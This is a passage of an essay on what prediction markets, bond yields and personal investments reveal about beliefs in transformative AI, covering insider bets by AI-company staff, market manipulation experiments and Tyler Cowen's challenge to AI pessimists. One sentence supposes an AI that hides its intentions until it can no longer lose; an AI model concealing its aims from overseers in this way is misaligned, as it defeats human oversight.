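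The formula gives a number for Ana's credence, where the price alone gives only a bound, but it requires knowing her wealth. If she spends $500 and has $10,000, her credence is 24%. If she has $100,000, it is 20.4%, barely above the market price. Anyone can look up Polymarket trades on a public blockchain, but the accounts (called wallets) don't carry their owners' names, and an owner may have plenty of money elsewhere. If so, anyone who treats the wallet as the trader's entire wealth will overestimate the trader's confidence. In the extreme case, if someone opens a new wallet and spends all of it on one contract, f is 100% and the formula gives a credence of 100% at any price.

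An old position can also mislead readers about what its holder believes now. Suppose Ana had $1,000 and bought 250 contracts at 20 cents, and the price has since risen to 40 cents. Her contracts are now worth $100 of her $1,050 total. If she is still following the Kelly rule, she must now think the event is 46% likely, because with a lower estimate she would have sold some contracts. But she may not have looked at her account since the price rose.

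An observer also has to rule out hedging and the other motives that affect private bets. A trader may hold a small position only because there was nothing more to buy at a good price.

### Traders who already know

Under the Kelly formula, someone who knows the outcome in advance should bet everything they have. Some people who work at AI companies appear to have bet using inside knowledge.

Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had fired an employee. The employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

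*OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales that the same WIRED investigation used. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious. The bets were on events that included the launches of Sora (OpenAI's video generator), GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser. Bets from 13 new wallets totaled more than $309,000 in the hours before the browser launch. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet on his return and made more than $16,000. The wallet then became inactive.

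These are little more than grounds for suspicion. Many people open new wallets, and a search that starts from successful bets placed just before an announcement will also find some lucky guesses. Luck is a less likely explanation when thirteen new wallets buy the same thing within a few hours.

Prosecutors have made a more detailed case against a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, though it isn't about AI releases. Fortune (2026) reports that the bets were on rankings in Google's annual "Year in Search", such as which people would trend most. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in the autumn of 2025 and made about $1.2 million after looking at confidential data. No court has ruled on the allegations. If every contract had won, he would have paid about 70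 cents for each dollar he got back. Someone who saw only the prices would have inferred that Spagnuolo was at least 70% confident, but according to prosecutors he already knew the answers.

Insider trades make a price a better forecast but a worse guide to what outsiders think. Suppose a contract on the release of a new model this month jumps from 30 to 70 cents with no public news. If an employee is buying, 70 cents may still be too low, but the jump doesn't mean the public has become more optimistic about AI. Outsiders who suspect an insider may stop trading, as Ana did when a stranger offered her a cheap ticket on an exam, leaving even fewer people to set the price.

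Kalshi and Polymarket had courted people with inside information and described their trades as a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But by June 2026 the industry was hurrying to curb such trading, as ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes. If the exchanges succeed, prices for AI releases will probably become less accurate and more like the opinion of an informed public.

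### Can one person move the price?

Some people might want a contract to show a high or low chance of AGI because journalists and investors read the number. They can sometimes move it cheaply on a site with an automated market maker.

Manifold's program holds y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts in reserve and sets the price of "yes" at n/(n + y). With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. When someone spends 106 units of play money on "yes", the program adds 106 new contracts of each kind to its reserves, then gives the buyer as many "yes" contracts as it can without reducing the product of the two reserves below 1,000 × 1,000. The buyer gets about 202 contracts, and the price rises to 55%. If the true probability is 50%, those contracts are worth about 101 units on average, so the buyer has moved the forecast by five points at an expected loss of about 5 units.

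Whether the new price lasts depends on other traders. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. For each market, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by five points, place one that lowered it by five points, or do nothing. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days, about 600,000 observations in all, and once more after 60 days.

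Other traders undid part of the change, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. But after 60 days, prices were still higher than they would otherwise have been where the researchers had bet "yes", and lower where they had bet "no". The effect was weaker in markets with more traders, more comments, or a duplicate on another platform. Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a follow-up on Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars.

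In a 1990s experiment, by contrast, Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers may broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be, which makes a wrong price easier to spot. Traders on a contract about AGI have no such agreement, so they are more likely to take a five-point move as news. The move was also small enough to look plausible, whereas a jump from 20% to 80% might attract people eager to bet against it.

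*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) showed that malicious traders with limited budgets have a limited effect on the price, while well-informed traders make money and gain influence over time. This protection is weaker for long contracts, because if a contract settles in 2035, a manipulator won't lose his money, and anyone who bet against him won't be paid, until then. The paper's model also implies that when traders are averse to risk, the final price depends partly on the opening price. If an AI question opens at 50% and only a handful of people trade on it, a later price of 45% may depend a good deal on where it opened.

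### The record so far

Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 20 cents happen about 20% of the time, events priced at 70 cents about 70% of the time, and so on. Rasooly and Rozzi found Manifold very well calibrated, and about as accurate as more traditional prediction markets, even though most of its traders can't win money for themselves.

Kalshi's inflation contracts have also forecast well. According to Angelini, the average inflation rate implied by their prices had a typical error of 0.17 percentage points for the main American consumer price index. Repeating the previous month's figure gave an error of 0.33 points, and averaging the last three months gave 0.28. The contracts' advantage was smaller for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

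Good calibration on thousands of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI. Suppose a site prices 1,000 questions at 20%, and 200 of the events happen. If 50 of those questions were about AI and 25 of those events happened, the site's probabilities for AI were much too low, even though its overall calibration was perfect. This is a realistic worry because superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did about as well as experts over all the questions but gave far too little probability to the AI benchmark results.

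The inflation record also rests on dozens of monthly releases. Nobody can build a similar record on the arrival of AGI, because it will happen at most once. The nearest substitute is a record on AI questions that resolve sooner, but someone can forecast benchmark scores well and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive.

### Real money, play money and no money

Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus produce their numbers in different ways, though news reports often put them side by side. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people risk their own money. Polymarket handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024, and traders have a good reason to correct large errors in the prices of popular contracts. But real money also introduces the problems of interest, hedging and wealth, and it attracts people with inside information.

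Manifold had around 10,000 active users when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment. Its traders competed for leaderboard places and could turn winnings into charitable donations. Nobody can insure a salary with play money, so hedging is hardly a concern. Long waits still matter, because a trader who puts play money into a question about 2035 can't use it on one that settles next week. Many people also trade for fun. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everyone has the same belief and trades only for excitement. The price can still equal that belief, because traders look for the cheapest way to get that excitement. The trades in such a market don't show that anyone disagrees, and a large position doesn't show that its owner is confident.

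Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy rather than trade. The site shows roughly the middle forecast, with more weight on recent ones. The 17% chance it gave Miles Brundage of winning his bet with Gary Marcus summarized the forecasts of 54 people, and didn't depend on their wealth, their dislike of risk or the interest they could earn elsewhere. But careless forecasters lose only points, and a very confident or well-informed person can't move the number further by betting more.

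The same people can produce different numbers on different sites. Suppose two of ten traders give an event a 90% chance and the other eight give it 5%. If they have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, their trades would set a market price of 22 cents. If they entered the same probabilities on Metaculus, the site would show 5%.

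## Do interest rates contain a forecast of transformative AI?

Prediction markets on AI are small enough that a few enthusiasts can set their prices. The market for American government bonds is much harder to move. Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds in early 2023, and anyone who bought one maturing in 2053 was making some judgment about the next thirty years.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a bond that pays 5% when people expect 3% inflation has a real rate of 2%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save for that time. If most people want to borrow and few want to lend, real rates must rise.

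### The formula

Suppose Ana has logarithmic utility and expects to spend 2% more next year than this year. A dollar next year is worth about 2% less to her than a dollar today because she'll be richer, and another 1% less because she is impatient. She will lend $100 for a year only if she gets back about $103 in today's prices. If she also thinks there is a 2% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, she will want about $105.

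Economists write this as

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of people's spending, and γ measures how fast extra spending loses its value. (With logarithmic utility, γ is 1.) In Ana's case, ρ is 1% and g is 2%, which gives 3% without the risk of extinction and 5% with it. If g were 30%, a common benchmark for growth after transformative AI, r would be 31%. In the data that Chow and colleagues collected, real rates had never gone above 5%.

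Ana can't raise the rate by herself. But if everyone expected 30% growth and banks still charged 3%, nearly everyone would try to borrow against their future income, and nobody would want to lend. The rate would have to rise until some people preferred lending.

Expecting either an AI-driven boom or human extinction raises r in this formula. Chow and colleagues count this as an advantage over share prices, which could rise if investors expected a boom and fall if they expected extinction. Even an expected boom might not raise share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. The disadvantage is that a high real rate wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

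Real interest rates were low at the end of 2022, when the American 30-year rate was 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

### Do real rates follow growth?

Chow and colleagues compared real rates with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. They took the rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. On a simple reading, a real rate of 1.6% corresponds to American growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade.

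This is weaker evidence than the same number of independent data points would be, because the ten years after 2001 share nine years with the ten years after 2002, and the four economies tend to boom and slump together. The paper version adds two tests, and both support the link. One uses surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries over about 30 years, which give a better measure of the inflation people expected. The other uses surges in valuable patents, a source of good news about growth that has little to do with interest rates.

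Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that other economists have found a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates. Those economists mostly used shorter-term rates or different measures of expected inflation. High short-term rates can slow an economy for a year or two, which hides any effect of growth on rates. None of the data come from an economy growing at 30% a year, so applying the pattern to transformative AI means relying on the theory.

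Chow and colleagues found essentially no evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The closest evidence is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show how much a shared danger would change a national interest rate.

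### From a timeline to a rate

Chow and colleagues used forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, to estimate how a published AI timeline would affect interest rates. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If it arrived, there was a 15% chance that everyone would die and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year. Without transformative AI, growth stayed at 1.8%.

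With no chance of transformative AI, the 30-year real rate in their model is 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities it is 5.9%. They also tried other timelines:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

If transformative AI were certain to kill everyone, a promise of $100 in 30 years would be worth something only if AI had not arrived by then. Cotra's yearly figures add up to a 63% chance that it arrives in that time, so investors would pay only 37% of the usual price for the promise. If humanity survived, a buyer at that price would earn 6.3% a year instead of 2.8%. If AI were certain to be safe, the rate would still be 5.8%, because most people would be so rich by the end that $100 would hardly matter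 to them.

Chow and colleagues conclude that markets are "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years, and that investors don't seem to put high odds on transformative AI even within 30 to 50 years. The table supports the first conclusion well if investors respond to AI as the formula assumes, because an extra 6.5 or 13 percentage points on the real interest rate would be obvious.

The second conclusion is much weaker. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues say that this is a known fault of simple models and that the three-point difference between the two calculations is what matters. But to infer a forecast from the actual rate, one has to know what the rate would have been without AI. The model misses the actual rate by 1.2 points, about as much as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would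 add to the rate.

Ordinary events can also move rates that far. The American 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute this to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the central bank's response, which is surely more plausible than a sudden change in investors' expectations about AI. But if those expectations changed gradually and moved rates by one point, the effect could easily go unnoticed among movements of that size.

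### Who would push the rate up?

A low rate is better evidence of what investors believe than of when AI will arrive. To infer AI's arrival from investors' beliefs, Chow and colleagues rely on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. They estimate that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, about $1 trillion is at stake in the American Treasury market alone. Investors are unlikely to leave that much money unclaimed.

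Market prices can reveal even secret information. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian saw that shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, while shares in producers of other metals the bomb might have used were flat. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, which was still secret. The investors who bought lithium shares had already made their profit by the time he looked, whereas an investor who is right about AI may have to wait many years.

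Suppose Lena has $100,000 and thinks that real rates should be three percentage points higher. She can take a short position by borrowing $200,000 of inflation-linked bonds that make a single payment in 20 years and selling them, in the hope of buying them back for less. If their real rate rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, their price falls by 44% and she makes $88,000. If the rate first falls by two points, their price rises by 49% and she loses $98,000. Her broker will then probably close the position before rates can rise as she expected.

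Lena is betting on when other investors will change their minds about AI. If they see only a year ahead that AI will transform the economy, she could pay to borrow bonds for a decade and collect when money is worth much less to her. She would collect nothing if AI killed everyone without warning.

Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who refuses the trade for this last reason must believe that AI will take over very suddenly and that investors won't see it coming. That is fair, but they also list the risk that rates will move the wrong way first, which is reason enough for caution even if AI develops slowly and visibly. They add that borrowing to spend now doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. If Lena thought humanity had a 50% chance of dying out next year and otherwise expected the same income, she should want to borrow at any real rate below 100%. (What individuals should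 do about such beliefs is a separate matter.) But banks won't lend her much, so her borrowing would have no visible effect on the rate.

How many people share her view therefore matters a great deal. Chow and colleagues suggest treating asset prices as roughly the wealth-weighted average of investors' opinions. If the owners of 5% of all wealth gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else gave it none, the 30-year rate would rise by about 0.65 points (5% of 13). Nobody could distinguish that rise from an ordinary year's movements. Whether the low rate should change those people's minds depends on whether the owners of the other 95% have considered the evidence on AI and rejected it or have never looked at it, and the rate would be the same in either case.

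### Do people who expect AI save less?

The formula also assumes that people who expect transformative AI will save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes an economy in which they save far more and interest rates still rise.

In his model, AI takes over all human work as soon as it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the basic version, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour. Households therefore save about 80% of the economy's output at first, each trying to increase its share. Since they all do the same, nobody's share grows, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

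So much saving would normally make borrowing cheap. It doesn't here because only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Money lent to someone else counts for nothing, so lenders want a high interest rate to make up for the AI labour they may miss. The return on capital itself falls as more of it piles up. These are the interest rates in the model's first year:

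| Timeline | Rate | Without competition for AI labour | With competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One-year | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Cotra | 30-year | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | One-year | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| Metaculus | 30-year | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Like Chow and colleagues, Maresca predicts that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates, but by much more. If his model were right, low rates would be even stronger evidence that people don't expect transformative AI. But no real country saves close to 80% of its output, and Maresca himself calls these savings rates extreme. The result also depends on bonds earning no share of AI labour. If they earned a share, as capital does, they would pay the same return as capital, and all that saving would push both returns down.

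His later work instead finds that AGI could lower interest rates. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model with different kinds of household. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the real return on safe assets falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because good news about AI may enrich people who own risky assets while lowering the expected spending of the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds.

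Omar, the translator who expects AI to cut his spending to a third, shows why. In the formula, his g is heavily negative, so he would accept even a negative real rate in order to save. Nadia expects to be ten times richer. If people like her keep their wealth in shares and most bondholders are like Omar, safe rates can fall while average income soars. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it would only dampen the rise in rates, because the rich have most of the wealth and their wish to spend early would dominate. The unresolved disagreement is about whether people like Nadia or people like Omar set the price of a safe bond.

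Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more when they are unsure about the future. If γ is 2 and next year's growth could easily turn out 10 points higher or lower than expected, this extra saving lowers the real rate by about two points, enough to offset the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Some growth consists of new products, which can give even rich people a reason to save. If Nadia expects AI to discover an expensive treatment that will give her 20 more healthy years, she may want more money in 2040 even if she is already rich by then.

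PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower real rates over the medium term even as it raises long-run growth, because people will save out of caution and governments' finances will look healthier. Whether or not PIMCO is right, if bond traders share its view, low rates are weaker evidence that they expect little from AI, since they could expect a lot from it and still accept low rates.

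### What happens when a new model comes out?

The level of interest rates has many causes, so some economists look at how rates change when there is news about AI. *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of a paper by Andrews and Farboodi (2025), studied 15 release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. It compared bond yields (the interest rates that buyers earn at current prices) 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after each release. Long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points).

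Yields moved about as much as usual around releases, but mostly in one direction. The researchers had expected larger moves than usual, up after some releases and down after others.

The latest version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields again fell, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this could be luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the change in yields around those. After allowing for the many bonds they had tested, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance was 3.9% for the 15-day window and 13.2% for a 30-day window. The second figure is too high to rule out luck.

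They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed at the time. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier when 17 of the releases came out and later when 13 did. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, as one would expect if investors were responding to progress in AI.

There are reasons for doubt. More than half of the release dates are in 2025, and the windows overlap so much that an average trading day falls inside about two of the longer ones. This leaves few days outside them for comparison. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which may be too early to be explained by the advance access some outsiders get. The evaluation group METR, for example, got GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release.

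Most of the releases in the first study were closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many more open models, which anyone can download and modify. Using a 15-day window, he found that 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the 24 closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the 23 open ones. For all 47 together, the effect was close to zero.

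This makes it harder to read the fall as investors' judgment of AI progress, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Metaculus forecasts of general AI also moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release. Björkegren tested whether the models' quality, their distance from the best available or their country of origin explained the difference, and none did consistently. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of his tests he couldn't distinguish it from the general trend.

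He suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would raise rates. He also acknowledges that release dates may coincide with other news by chance. With only a few dozen releases, this is hard to rule out.

### What could a fall mean?

By the formula, a fall in real rates means investors expect less growth, less danger or both. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release in their latest sample would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year (if γ is 2), or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. Either would make a bond worthless to its owner, so we can't tell from its yield which one investors have in mind.

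Added together, these effects are too large. Björkegren calculates that the 2023 and 2024 releases in the first study would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points and the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 3 points. Unless that chance kept rising between releases, it must have been at least 3% a year before them. But the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. If 3 points of that rate came from the chance of extinction or abundance, then impatience, growth and everything else must have added up to −1.4%.

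Part of the fall in ordinary yields can't come from a changed risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi point out that an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond due on the same day would both be worthless if everyone were dead, so news about extinction shouldn't change their relative price. But Björkegren found that 30-year inflation-linked yields fell by only 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases, about half as much as ordinary yields. The rest of the fall looks like a change in expected inflation.

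Yields could also fall for other reasons as investors become more hopeful about AI. One is the worry among bondholders in Maresca's later model. Another is that AI makes American government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* reports that 10-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 events and by 9 basis points over fifteen days. It suggests that investors accept less interest because they expect AI to improve the government's finances. A third is a glut of savings, if most of the gains from AI go to rich households that save a lot.

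The effect may even reverse over time. In the model in Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), optimism about AI raises real rates while companies are building, but once they have built enough, the economy settles at a lower real rate than it started with. A bond maturing in 30 years would cover both periods.

Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news for AI progress, and most of these explanations don't account for that. They suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, forecasters became more confident around those 13 releases too, though their confidence rose less than around the other 17.

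### Five ways to get 5%

Even if the formula is correct and everyone has the same beliefs, a real rate is a mixture of the probability of transformative AI, the growth it would bring, the risk of extinction and people's preferences. Here are five sets of beliefs and preferences that each produce a one-year real rate of about 5%:

| Expected growth this year | Chance of extinction this year | Impatience (ρ) | How fast extra spending loses value (γ) |
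|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| 9% chance of 30%, otherwise 2% | None | 1% | 1 |
| 4% | None | 1% | 1 |
| 2% | None | 3% | 1 |
| 2% | None | 1% | 2 |

The people in the first row fear extinction, those in the second think an AI boom may be about to start, and those in the last two expect nothing unusual. Someone who saw the rate rise from 3% to 5% would need surveys, growth forecasts or other prices to tell which row was closest to the truth.

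The interest rate is stronger evidence against a forecast when no plausible combination of that forecast and other influences would produce the rate. Suppose the owners of most of the world's wealth thought transformative AI had an even chance of arriving within five years. Something else would then have to lower the 30-year real rate by more than ten percentage points to keep it near 2%. Fear of losing wages and general caution might do that in some models, but most economists would find it easier to believe that these owners don't expect transformative AI that soon.

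## What do people's own investments, debts and savings reveal?

Bond prices combine the beliefs of millions of people, most of whom have never published a view on AI. A forecaster's own savings should be easier to interpret. Tyler Cowen had earlier asked commentators in general to disclose their portfolios. Since at least 2025, he has asked people who fear an AI catastrophe why, if they believe it, they aren't betting that share prices will fall.

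### Cowen's challenge

A short position is one way to make that bet, but its losses have no limit if the price keeps rising. A put is safer. It gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value when the asset's price falls.

Suppose a share in an index fund costs $100, and Marta pays $2 for a put, the right to sell one share at $70 at any time in the next two years. If the fund drops to $50, she can buy a share for $50 and sell it for $70. The $20 difference is ten times what she paid for the put. If the fund never falls below $70, she loses the $2.

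In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen advised worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts of this kind, with strike prices well below the current price, and to keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments. They wouldn't need to borrow, and if their fears proved wrong, they could think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. He thinks that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include some lesser catastrophe that would make the puts pay off well before everyone died. Some worried people say that markets are bad at pricing such risks, but he replies that this gives them all the more reason to buy. Since few of them do, he suspects they sense deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

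He is much less interested in which shares they own. He calls those "easy bets", because the owner can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return for the risk. A put usually loses money for people with ordinary beliefs, because the seller charges for taking the risk. Buying one therefore takes some conviction that owning an index fund doesn't require.

Cowen is right about that difference, but Marta's put would be a rather poor test of her fear of AI. It pays ten times its cost if the fund halves within two years, so she breaks even if she thinks there is a 10% chance of that. If recessions, wars and other ordinary causes account for 6 percentage points, AI has to account for the other 4, which comes to about 18% over ten years. And if only half of AI catastrophes would crash the market first, she has to think a catastrophe within ten years is about 37% likely to break even. Someone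 who puts it at 15% is very worried by most people's standards, but still shouldn't buy the put at this price.

Marta might also value the put as insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after a crash, her break-even probability falls to about 5%, and she should buy the put even if she expects nothing bad from AI. The same would be true of many people with savings, but most of them never buy puts, so we can infer little from this about how likely they think a crash is. The same habits probably explain much of what Cowen sees among people who worry about AI.

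### Bullish pessimists

Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it will kill everyone. Chivers concluded that a short position would be a terrible idea if AI boosts the economy and pointless if it kills everyone.

A numerical example supports his first point. Suppose Marta thinks that over the next five years there is a 70% chance that shares will double, a 10% chance that an AI disaster will halve them, and a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone without warning. If she sells $100 of shares short, she loses $100 in the first case and gains $50 in the second. Counting the third case as zero, she loses $65 on average. She would gain $65 on average by owning the same shares, even though she thinks there is a 30% chance of disaster. This doesn't refute Cowen's suggestion, because she can own shares and also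 buy a few puts.

People who worry about AI safety do seem to invest as Chivers's view implies. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that the investment advice he has had from them is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the shares, which he didn't. Some recommend large investments in calls on index funds (options that, unlike puts, gain when prices rise). He explains that they expect AI to become transformative and think it may then cause human extinction. The first belief matters far more to an investor, so they and the optimists want much the same portfolio. He thinks it "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

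This is one journalist's account of the people he knows. If it is typical, owning Nvidia helps distinguish both groups from people who think AI is a bubble, but not from each other. Strange Loop Canon, a blog that took up Cowen's question, likewise complains that worried people who point to their Nvidia profits have bet on AI becoming big and influential, but not on it being "deadly".

The calls are better evidence than Cowen's remark about long positions suggests. A call with a strike price far above today's market price expires worthless unless the market soars, so a buyer who is totally wrong won't earn a normal return. By Cowen's own standard, someone who spends $10,000 a year on such calls has shown real belief in the first part of the forecast.

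Fear of extinction needn't even make shares look overpriced. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, answers Cowen with a "doomer DCF" (a discounted cash flow, which values shares by adding up future profits and counting later ones for less). It puts the main American share index at 20 times the next year's profits, the same multiple at which he says it trades. A simple formula shows how this can happen. If companies pay out all their profits, the multiple is

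1/(r + δ − g),

where r is the return investors require, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of profits. With r at 8%, no extinction risk and growth of 3%, the multiple is 20. If AI raises growth to 8% and adds a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it is still 20. An investor who believes the second set of numbers has no reason to sell to one who believes the first. Shapira seems to find interest rates harder to explain, since he calls that part of the discussion "Where Cowen Has Me". Faster growth and extinction risk both raise interest rates, so there they don't cancel out.

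### Right about the fall, wrong about the date

Some people who expect a crash decline to buy puts because they don't know when it will come. Suppose Marta predicts that an AI disaster will halve the index fund, and she is right:

| Date | Price of the fund | Marta's puts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | $100 | She pays $5,000 for the right to sell 2,500 shares at $70 |
| January 2028 | $130 | Worth very little |
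| January 2029 | $160 | They expire, and she gets nothing |
| June 2029 | $80 | She has none left |

She forecast the disaster and the size of the fall correctly, but she lost $5,000. A put that ran for another year wouldn't have helped, because the earlier boom had lifted the price so far that it was still $80 after the fall, above the put's $70 strike price. To profit from the put she bought, she would have needed to know the date of the fall and the path of prices before it.

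A short seller would have had the same trouble as Lena had with her bonds. By January 2029 the short seller would have been losing $60 a share, though she would have made $20 a share if she could have held on until June.

Marta could have bought new puts when the old ones expired, as Strange Loop Canon suggests. If they again cost 2% of the fund's price and let her sell at 30% below that price, another $5,000 would have bought about 1,560 puts with a selling price of $112. Those would have paid $50,000 in June, for a profit of $40,000 after subtracting the $10,000 she spent on both sets. With the same payout, she could lose $5,000 on each of nine attempts, over 18 years, and still break even on the tenth.

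So uncertainty about the date is a weaker excuse than it sounds if the crash is certain and puts stay cheap, but Marta can't count on either. If other investors got nervous and puts tripled in price, she could afford only two failures. And if she thinks there is a good chance that the crash will never come, she may spend the rest of her life buying puts that never pay out.

### Will there be time to collect?

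Cowen's argument works only if investors notice the disaster and survive for a while. Someone who expects an AI to hide its intentions until it can no longer lose won't expect the market to fall first, so puts are worthless to them. Even if the disaster is visible, a put helps its owner only if exchanges and brokers still work and there is something left to buy. Shares might also keep rising while people lost control, if companies run by AI were very profitable.

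Strange Loop Canon found a weakness in this reply. To refuse every such bet, a person has to believe both that they are right and that they can't convince other investors before the sudden catastrophe they expect. But many people who expect one work hard to convince the public. If they think they might succeed, they should also think prices might fall as opinion shifts.

That is a good argument for puts on AI companies, whose profits would suffer if a frightened public demanded strict limits. It is a weaker argument for puts on the whole market, which might hardly react. The blogger at first thought the pessimists were wrong to say they couldn't bet, but he changed his mind about those who can't say what will happen or when. He notes that a bank would design a special contract for someone with a few million dollars, but it would be complicated and expensive.

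Cowen's inference therefore works best against the fairly small group of people who have ample savings and keep predicting visible AI disasters within a year or two, but buy no protection. It is reasonable to wonder how firmly they believe their predictions. The inference works badly against someone who expects a long boom and then a sudden end.

### Borrowing to enjoy the last years

Pessimists who borrow get money now and don't need anyone else to panic later, so Caplan expects sincere pessimists to borrow massively. One of his readers agreed, and wondered why the pessimists didn't also bet Caplan far larger sums.

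Whether they should depends on the interest rate. Suppose a man can borrow for five years at a real rate r and repay everything at the end. He thinks humanity will survive that long with probability s, and apart from the danger he would be happy to spend the same amount every year. Borrowing a little is worthwhile if

s × (1 + r)^5 < 1.

| Real interest rate on the loan | Chance of extinction within five years above which he should borrow |
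|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 60% |

He can use these figures only to decide whether to borrow at all. With logarithmic utility, he should borrow until his later spending is s × (1 + r)^5 times what he spends now. If he thinks extinction is 30% likely and can borrow at 5%, he should plan to spend 11% less later than he does now. He might borrow for a better holiday and a newer car, and Caplan would hardly notice. If he thinks extinction is 90% likely, he should plan to spend 87% less, and his debts would be enormous. Caplan's test suits people who are nearly certain of extinction within a few years, and most people who worry about AI aren't that certain.

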